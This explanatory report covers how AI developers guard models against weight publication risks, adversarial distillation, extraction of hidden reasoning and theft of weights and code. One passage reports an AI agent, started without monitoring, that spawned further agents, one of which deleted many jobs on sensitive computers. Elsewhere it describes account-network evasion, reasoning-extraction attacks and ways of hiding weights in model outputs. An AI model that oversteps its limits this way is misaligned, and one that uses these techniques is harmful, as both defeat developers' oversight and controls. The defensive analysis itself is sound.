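Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* against banning the publication of model weights. Fine-tuning can remove a downloaded model's refusals, but Gomes points out that the same weakness exists wherever a provider sells fine-tuning, so a ban would block one route without fixing the underlying problem. A ban would also hurt most countries, which cannot train a leading model themselves and have few other ways to get one they can adapt. If governments cut off that supply, Gomes expects some users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and other unmonitored sources. Gomes would rather put controls in the hardware, for example with chips that can prove what they have been running.

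A host has more ways to respond to a weakness in the training method than a developer that has published its weights, even if the weakness is the same. It can reject the training file, audit the tuned model, filter its answers and close the customer's account. The best audits still miss many harmful models, and a customer can train a model to disguise its answers from an output filter. But the host keeps the training file and the logs, so it can investigate later and permanently delete the tuned version.

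A host can also stop selling fine-tuning. Gomes wrote that most commercial models offered it, which is less true after the closures of 2026.

Gomes's argument about displacement is harder to answer. A customer whom OpenAI turns away can download a Qwen model and tune it without supervision. Kembery and colleagues add that limits on fine-tuning may most affect people who use less common languages, such as the newspaper in Kashmir. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of this activity where someone can audit it, and a good managed fine-tuning service comes close to this. Gomes's paper therefore makes a better case for providers keeping such services open and checking them properly than for publishing the weights of the strongest models.

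### Research without the weights

Outside researchers can send a hosted model thousands of requests and record its answers, but they usually cannot examine the activations that produced an answer or alter part of the network to test an explanation. They also have no copy of the model, so nobody can repeat their experiments after the provider retires it. A method such as *CANARY* needs a model's activations, so outsiders have to develop it on open-weight models or get a developer's help. Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting access now could waste a period in which models are still fairly safe to study.

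Shevlane proposes two remedies. In the first, the researcher writes an analysis program and sends it to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the results. This keeps the weights on the developer's machines, but research is slow because the researcher has to submit another program to follow up on anything surprising. The developer must also make sure that the program doesn't hide pieces of the weights in its results. Limiting the size of the results would help. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so one megabyte of results could hold only 1/200,000 of the file.

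The other remedy is to give deeper access to approved researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. They could explore freely, but the developer would choose who examines its product and might exclude its critics. Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of outside access. *Structured access* leaves open how deep the access should go, including whether researchers could study single neurons or only broader patterns across a layer.

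The audit study by Egler and colleagues shows what outsiders could do in 2025 with a much simpler arrangement, OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. None of the three researchers worked at OpenAI, and two had ties to its competitor Anthropic. The service let them train altered versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including deliberately harmful ones, and compare their answers with those of the originals. It did not give them the weights, but their auditor needed only the training files and the models' answers.

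Use controls did hinder the team, which ran the auditor on Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic's safeguards made Opus 4 refuse to work with ciphers or material about weapons. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is a bigger obstacle for later researchers, since a group that had never used the service could not have started the same study there after 7 May 2026.

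## How do developers stop rivals copying a model through its answers?

The answers in a fine-tuning file can come from another model. For instance, a company can distil some of Claude's programming ability by giving Claude 100,000 programming tasks, saving the replies and training its own model on them. The company's model gains some of that ability even though Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's computers.

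### How ability passes from teacher to student

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The training lowers the same total, L, as ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the wanted ones. Averaged over many answers to one prompt, that total is

average L = H(T) + Σ T(y) log(T(y) / S(y))

where T(y) is the probability that the teacher gives the answer y, and S(y) is the probability that the student gives it. H(T) measures how much the teacher's answers vary, which the student cannot change. The sum after it measures the gap between the two models. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does.

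Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the teacher gives the first 90% of the time. A student that gives each answer half the time has a gap of 0.37. If it learns to give the first answer 80% of the time, the gap falls to 0.04. The student's developer never sees the teacher's probabilities, but a large enough sample of answers reflects them.

Distillation is cheap because imitating a solution takes less work than discovering one. If a model solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts, its developer has to pay for about 1,000 attempts, and for a way to check them, to get one good solution to train it on. If the developer instead collects answers from a stronger model that solves the task half the time, it gets a good solution for about every two requests. The developer still needs computing power for training. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from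 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the trained model's ability depends partly on that computing power and partly on how many answers the developer collects.

AI companies also routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The mathematics is the same with or without permission, so a provider usually can't recognise illicit distillation from a single request.

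A student model doesn't necessarily learn the teacher's safeguards. Training makes it more like the teacher only on prompts similar to those in the training file, so a file of programming tasks with no refusals doesn't teach it when to refuse. The student's developer also doesn't get the provider's filters or account checks. That developer could add its own safeguards, so a distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) complains that companies have released such models without safeguards to match their abilities.

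A model can also learn a dangerous skill from harmless material. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, then tested them on cybersecurity benchmarks. The quality of the training material clearly affected their scores. A filter that blocks every request for an attack would therefore not stop a rival from copying much of the skill needed to carry one out.

### Three campaigns against Claude

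In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts.

| | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the company wanted | Main evidence Anthropic gave |
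|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning; grading of other answers; acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Long tasks with tools, programming, data analysis, vision | The same kind of data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Programming and the use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's published product plans |

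Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, probably because it considered the newer answers more valuable.

The accounts did not stand out by volume. Sixteen million exchanges divided by 24,000 accounts is about 667 each, so a cap of 1,000 exchanges would not have touched the average account, even if the cap had covered the account's whole life. Under a cap of *c* exchanges, someone who wants *N* of them needs

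accounts = *N* / *c*

With a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account, collecting 16 million exchanges would have taken 16,000 accounts, a third fewer than these companies had. A cap of 100 would have raised the number to 160,000, but a programmer using the model legitimately can reach that cap in a day.

The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between the campaigns. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, each handled at least 3,400 exchanges on average, while the other two companies' accounts averaged under 600. A lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would then have stopped most of Moonshot's traffic until it opened more accounts.

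### Looking for networks of accounts

Later campaigns spread their requests even more thinly. OpenAI noticed low-level activity at the beginning of July 2026, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, too few for any usable rate limit to catch. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

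Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well either, because the resellers replace them. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The reseller's networks spread traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single ban could shut them down.

The accounts in a network share traits that can link them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. A request for careful data analysis is innocent on its own, but tens of thousands of variations on it are hard to explain as ordinary work when they come from hundreds of accounts and all target one narrow ability.

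Repetitive prompts can be much stronger evidence of copying when they come from a group of linked accounts, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1% of honest accounts send prompts as repetitive as a distiller's. A provider with a million honest customers would ban 10,000 of them if it banned accounts on this sign alone. Now suppose 50 accounts share a payment card and ten of them show the sign. If all 50 were honest and had nothing else in common, the chance of ten or more showing it would be less than one in ten billion.

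However, people who share a payment card usually have something else in common. Fifty clerks at one firm might all send Claude nearly identical invoices, and a class of students might all send the same exercise on the same evening. So before banning the whole group, the provider needs further evidence, such as whether the prompts would make good training data.

In September 2026 three US agencies published advice on this. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies recommend that American AI companies do three things:

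- **Detect suspicious activity** in prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.
- **Alter the answers** subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the collected material is worth less.
- **Share intelligence** with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each.

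Sharing information is the easiest of these to justify, because a distiller that splits its requests evenly among five providers shows each one only a fifth of the pattern. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI has shared details of the July campaign through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. But with more sharing, more companies learn which accounts and networks a customer uses, even if a provider suspected that customer by mistake.

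Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often used to open accounts. Those routes exist for people who can't easily pay or who need special access, so the new checks also burden students and small firms.

### How strong are the accusations?

The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse. They also hold the logs, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence behind its February attributions and said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI wrote that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it could not tell whether all the activity was related. Its post gives no technical evidence for the link, and OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding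 further details for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

DeepSeek had faced similar accusations before. After DeepSeek released its model R1, OpenAI accused it of taking hidden reasoning through the API, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* OpenAI repeated the charge of "free-riding" in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

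Showing that these companies used American models' answers would not show how much they gained from them. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development rather than a supplement to it. But scale shows only how much material a company collected, and the company may have thrown much of it away. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, calls the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" and notes that working out how to train on another model's answers is itself a research problem, and that the resulting model doesn't always improve.

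Some other details in the advisory are also doubtful. The advisory says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Two models on that list came out after that period: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then the stated period is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to collect its answers.

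The figures in Anthropic's own report imply that MiniMax collected far more material from Claude than DeepSeek did. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek got 150 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used to train a leading model. Those tokens are unlikely to have been central to any DeepSeek model, although the company may have collected more from other providers. At the same rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have yielded 13 billion tokens. That is still a small fraction of a full training run, but it is a lot of material for the late stage of training, when a model learns to use tools or complete long programming tasks.

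CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that even temporary gains matter, because each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil improves the models they work with, and those models may soon help with AI research. MiniMax says its model M2.7 was the first to assist in its own training. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they settle on new restrictions.

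On this evidence, distillation probably helped some Chinese companies catch up faster in particular skills, especially programming and long tasks that use tools, but the evidence does not show that they would have been far behind without it. Anthropic has a reason to prefer the larger estimate. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that those limits have failed.

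### Hiding the reasoning

A modern model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often at much greater length than the answer. This reasoning is especially valuable to a rival copying the model because it contains the steps that led to a solution, including mistakes and corrections. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore show customers a summary and hide the full reasoning.

Anthropic tested how much this helps. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more tasks.

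That is a useful gain for the defender, but a student that scores 71.8% is hardly a failed copy. 许 gives no score for the student before this training, so we can't tell how much the student learned from the summaries. Summaries would be nearly useless to a rival if the student had started at 70%, but they would pass on most of the benefit if it had started at 40%.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). One group of student models learned from exact reasoning, and the other learned from the summaries and final answers that customers can see. Both groups started as the same model, but those trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both companies have now found an advantage in the same direction, though each was testing a defence it had already decided to use.

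Developers have to do more than leave the reasoning off the screen to hide it, because the model needs its earlier working to continue a long task. On Anthropic's API, the customer's software stores that working between requests. Anthropic encrypts it, so the software can send it back with the next message but cannot read it. Encryption alone did not protect the reasoning in the July campaign against OpenAI. The operators got models to reveal protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI has since fixed the fault they used, and it says that other companies' models had the same one.

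Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says the API now checks whether each block has come back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the API discard the block and continue without it. On the newest models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can use it, so a distiller who has saved thousands of conversations can't simply move them to a new account after a ban.

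Anthropic applied the first of these checks to new accounts before old ones, because most of the abuse it saw came from new accounts. The check covers accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar rule. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it.

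### Classifiers, bans and charges

Both companies also use classifiers to catch attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's works in two stages, and 许 reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. In the earlier example of a filter for very rare harmful requests, a similar rate meant that only 9% of blocks were correct. The share can be higher here because distillers send requests in bulk, so their attempts make up more of the traffic. Suppose 1% of a million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 90% of them. It makes 9,000 correct blocks and at most 990 mistaken ones, so about nine in ten blocks are correct. If attempts are ten times rarer, the correct share falls to a little under half.

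To measure its progress, OpenAI had six AI models try to extract reasoning in various ways. On average, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model was therefore on sale with this weakness weeks after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign.

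Such a large improvement is very unlikely to be an accident of the test. But OpenAI trained the newer model to resist this kind of attack and chose the attackers itself, so a distiller with a new method could do much better than 0.2%, at least until OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents account bans as part of the same system. According to 新智元, OpenAI has at times in 2026 banned between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and it removes whole networks together when it can. It aims to make distillation slower and more expensive, and to reduce how much material distillers get. A distiller gets far fewer answers for the cost of opening an account if the account is soon banned. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after the activity began.

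Anthropic also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September 2026 it went back to charging for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. To see why the charge matters, suppose that an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*. If the provider charges for every attempt, the average price of a success is

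*c* / *s*

With the success rates from OpenAI's test, the price of a success rises from about 1.9*c* to 500*c*. If the provider blocks every failed attempt and doesn't charge for blocked attempts, a success costs *c* at either rate, and the distiller can keep trying for free. Charging for blocked attempts has less effect on a flat-price subscription, where another request costs nothing until the allowance runs out. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

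### What the fall in harvested data means

Anthropic announced in October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific wording, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before, which is the same range.

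A collection that used to take a distiller a month would take ten months at a tenth of the old rate and more than eight years at a hundredth. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, so even ten months would leave the distiller with reasoning from an outdated model.

However, the estimate covers only reasoning, and distillers can still collect summaries and final answers. It also leaves out any harvesting that Anthropic can't see. If some distillers evaded the new classifiers without Anthropic noticing, the later total would omit what they collected, and the fall would look larger than it was. Better evidence could come from outside Anthropic, for instance if several providers compared their logs for the same networks before and after the change.

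Distillers blocked by one provider may also switch to another. Anthropic acknowledges that its own defences could achieve little overall if other developers, platforms and resellers remain easier targets. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. Because distillers pay for what they use, a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run and saves the cost of building defences, while the damage comes later and falls partly on its competitors.

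### What honest customers lose

In a developer's blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it. When a model works on its own inside a company's systems, its reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A customer who could read it might stop the model before it deletes a database, but a summary may leave out the sentence that would have warned them.

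This is the most serious drawback, because it worsens one kind of safety to improve another. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but it doesn't know what each customer wanted the model to do. Approved customers could perhaps read the reasoning from their own tasks under stricter terms, much as vetted security testers get fewer refusals. The provider would need to be confident in its vetting, since one dishonest customer could pass on a lot of material.

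Researchers also lose useful material when developers hide a model's reasoning. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning to users but then hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Some prominent early research on reasoning models had built on Gemini.

Anthropic's new checks on encrypted reasoning cause more routine trouble because they can reject common changes to a conversation. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing older messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the model's tools partway through. Developers can let the API discard the affected reasoning, but the model may then have to redo it, which can add considerably to the bill. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap and now offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools. People who use Claude through Anthropic's apps don't have to do anything.

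There are small benefits in return. A leaked conversation no longer exposes the private information in its hidden reasoning. Conversations that stay unchanged are also cheaper and faster to continue, because the provider can reuse more of its earlier computation.

Customers now lose money as well as time when Anthropic wrongly blocks their requests. If it blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, a customer who sends 100,000 a month would pay for up to 100 that Anthropic refused to answer. Most customers would barely notice the charge. But false alarms tend to cluster, so a firm whose ordinary work resembles extraction might pay for many more, and repeated blocks could also lower its usage limit.

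The agencies' proposal to alter answers would harm honest customers more than any of these measures. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a method that changes a model's word choices so that its answers become poor training material. In one experiment, it cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, but the teacher's accuracy was then only 80%. When the teacher's accuracy was about 70%, its answers no longer helped the student at all. Most of the altered reasoning looked sensible, apart from oddities such as bits of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

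A provider could use such a method only on accounts it suspects, leaving most customers unaffected. A distiller that is refused knows at once that it needs a new account, while one that gets spoiled answers wastes time and may damage the model it is training. If the distiller doesn't notice, the provider gains more than it would from a ban.

Distillers are the customers most likely to notice deliberately faulty answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, and a company that buys answers from several providers can compare them. An honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake has no such system and may put faulty code straight into a product. That customer would have no reason to appeal, because nothing would appear to be wrong. Fable 5's hidden limit on help with rival models drew much the same objection in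 June. Charging for a visible refusal also makes extraction more expensive, and it lets honest customers know that the answer is missing.

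## How are the weights and source code protected from theft?

Someone who steals Claude's weights gets the exact model, whereas a company that distils Claude gets only an approximation. The thief needs only computers that can run the model. As with downloaded open weights, the thief can then run it without the provider's filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Because theft defeats every limit on use at once, Shevlane's *Structured access* counts defences against it among the most basic reproduction controls.

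Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's hacking ability.

Stolen access is easier to deal with than stolen weights, because a company can cut off access to its model but can't cut off the use of a copy. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got an API key they should not have had, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

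### Fewer people and fewer machines

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in few places. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. The speaker expected developers to move the weights into data centres.

Access to the weights should also be limited to a few people. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) added a list of planned security measures to the public page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Anyone who needed direct access to the weights would have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Their access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

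Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of being bribed, blackmailed or deceived. The chance that a thief can use at least one of them is about 18%. If copying also requires approval from a second person in the group, the chance of theft falls to 1.7%, and if the company also cuts the group to five, it falls to 0.1%. These figures assume that each person's chance is independent, but in practice a thief who recruits one employee can ask whom to approach next. An approver in a hurry may also agree without checking.

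Monitoring can catch some of what these rules miss. Anthropic planned to set up decoys, including files of fake weights. Employees have no ordinary reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an alarm about unusual working hours.

But monitoring works only where it is switched on. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Quietly copying a file would not have drawn the same attention. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents, but according to rud.is, the company's monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computers.

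The strictest published design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks with no connection to the internet. Each enclave sits inside one building, behind interlocking doors, and nobody may be there alone. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run inside. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there, which would slow down a lot of ordinary research. To limit the delay, the draft lets them run quick experiments on a wider isolated network that doesn't hold the weights.

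### How long 2 terabytes take to leave

The size of a large model gives defenders an advantage that they don't have with passwords or customer records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If a developer caps the data leaving the secure area at 1 gigabyte an hour, the time needed to copy the weights out is

2,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per hour = 2,000 hours ≈ 83 days

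A thief who got past every other defence would still need almost three months to complete the transfer, and staff could notice and stop it in that time. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It reports that setting them had the useful side effect of making it work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The cap has to apply to the combined output of all the machines in the area. If 100 machines could each send 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief could copy the weights out in 20 hours instead of 83 days. The developer should also base its calculation on the smallest version of the model that a thief would find useful. Developers often compress weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and a thief could copy out a file of that size in 21 days under the area-wide cap.

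The larger difficulty is that a popular model has to send out a lot of data. A billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, also come to 2 terabytes. A cap of 1 gigabyte an hour would block nearly all of them, but a cap high enough to let them through would also allow someone to send out the weights in a day. The strict cap therefore has to apply to every other route out of the secure area, and the answers need separate checks for hidden pieces of the weights.

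*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a check. A model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, separately secured computer that has the seed can repeat the calculation and find which word the model should have picked. If somebody has tampered with the answer to hide data in it, some words will differ. Tiny rounding differences between machines also occasionally change a word in an untampered answer, so an attacker can still hide data, but only within that small amount of normal variation.

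In a test on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what someone could otherwise have sent. If the same rate held for the trillion-weight model, 2 terabytes of daily answers could carry at most 10 gigabytes of stolen data. The theft would then take at least 200 days instead of one, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Checking an answer is also typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because the second computer has the whole answer and can process all the words together.

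The rate may differ for much larger models, since the largest model tested had 30 billion weights. The second computer also needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more machine to guard. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, whose Frontier Safety Roadmap lists "provable inference" as one of two ambitious security research projects.

The SL5 draft avoids the problem of a billion answers because its network has no connection to the public. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Their cap relies on the weights being much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave, and they acknowledge that a developer would otherwise need other controls. They also suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, to save capacity.

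### Encryption, and machines that belong to someone else

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and while moving them between machines. A chip cannot calculate with ordinary encrypted numbers, however, so it has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Encrypted computing, usually called confidential computing, limits this to the inside of the chip. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity.
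2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with its key.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and the software. If it approves both, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, and encrypts any data again before sending it out.

Somebody who takes over the rest of the computer should then find only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues judge that current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. In their draft, they therefore call for chips that detect tampering and can erase their contents. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to request them years in advance.

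These gaps matter most when the developer doesn't own the machines. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon's cloud as well as directly. A forum post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and the post interprets this to include teams at the companies that host Claude, which have unusually good access to the hardware. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their impression, the protections were strong enough against partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights.

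Neither side published evidence that would settle this. The post's principle is a little too strong, because encrypted computing is meant to protect the weights even from the machine's owner. But as long as chip makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, a developer still has to trust the host's guards and staff. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers from more providers, whose security varies.

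A model on a customer's premises is more exposed. Google sells its proprietary Gemini models for this use through Google Distributed Cloud, to customers such as governments that want to keep data in their own buildings, and protects them with encrypted computing. A cap on outgoing data protects the model much less here, because the customer controls the building and the network. The developer relies on the chip, the contract and the customer's security.

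Models on phones and laptops are the most exposed, since every user has a copy. The main protection for the developer is that a phone can run only a fairly small model, so a thief gains much less by stealing it than by stealing the 2-terabyte file.

### What developers promise

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues distinguished 38 ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels:

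| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| **SL5** | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The SL5 draft compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

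Anthropic's current protections are closest to SL3. The company activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include more than 100 controls and are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and other attackers who don't work for a state. Earlier that month, Anthropic had changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of these protections. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

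In its August 2026 report, Anthropic also treats attacks by states that use previously unknown flaws as out of scope, and adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop them. The report lists ten controls on the weights, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents readers from judging how well the controls work.

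Outside reviews have mostly examined what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the parts of twelve companies' safety policies that cover protective measures, including those against theft, and the median score was 21%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 54%, so companies could already have promised much more. But these scores don't measure actual security, which may be much better or worse than a company's policy suggests.

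Testing the defences would require someone with access to them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. It had not used that power by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic has also become more cautious about promising results. Its roadmap commits the company to maintaining or improving its current protections, but Anthropic says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the policy rewrite that introduced these roadmaps, says this honesty is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers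 may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The models most worth stealing may arrive a year or more before the defences designed for them, judging by estimates from the SL5 Task Force and Anthropic. The Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, the core of the SL5 draft, would be feasible within one to two years.

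Tighter vetting and stronger barriers to distillation could lead to more attempts to steal model weights, because someone who wants a powerful model without safeguards would have fewer other ways to get one. Anthropic gives this as a reason to expect more attempts to steal its own weights.

### Why code is harder to contain

A developer's source code is much smaller than its weights. If the code for training a model took up 50 megabytes, a thief could copy it out in three minutes, even with outgoing data capped at 1 gigabyte an hour. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that the knowledge behind a model is also spread across documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, and a visitor can pick it up from a screen. Developers therefore rely more on dividing up the information so that few employees know all of it.

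What a copier could do with stolen code depends on which code it is:

- **Training code** contains the recipe for making the model. With enough data, chips and skill, a rival could use it to build a similar model and leave out the steps that teach it to refuse.
- **Model code** tells a computer how to calculate with the weights. A thief who already has the weights needs it or a substitute. Without the weights, it reveals the model's design but cannot reproduce its abilities.
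- **Client software** runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the model. A rival could copy its features, but would have to connect them to a model of its own.

Client software is the hardest of these to keep secret because the developer has to give it to users. Anthropic had given users Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work on a programmer's files, in a compressed form that is difficult for people to read. In March 2026, a packaging mistake put about half a million lines of the readable source code into an ordinary update, and copies spread online within hours.

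The leak showed competitors how Claude Code instructs the model, manages its tools and asks users for permission, along with some features that Anthropic had not announced. They could imitate all of this in their own products, but they could not recover from the leak Claude's weights, the code and data that Anthropic used to train it, or the classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers. Anyone who ran the leaked program with Claude still needed an account and was still subject to those classifiers.

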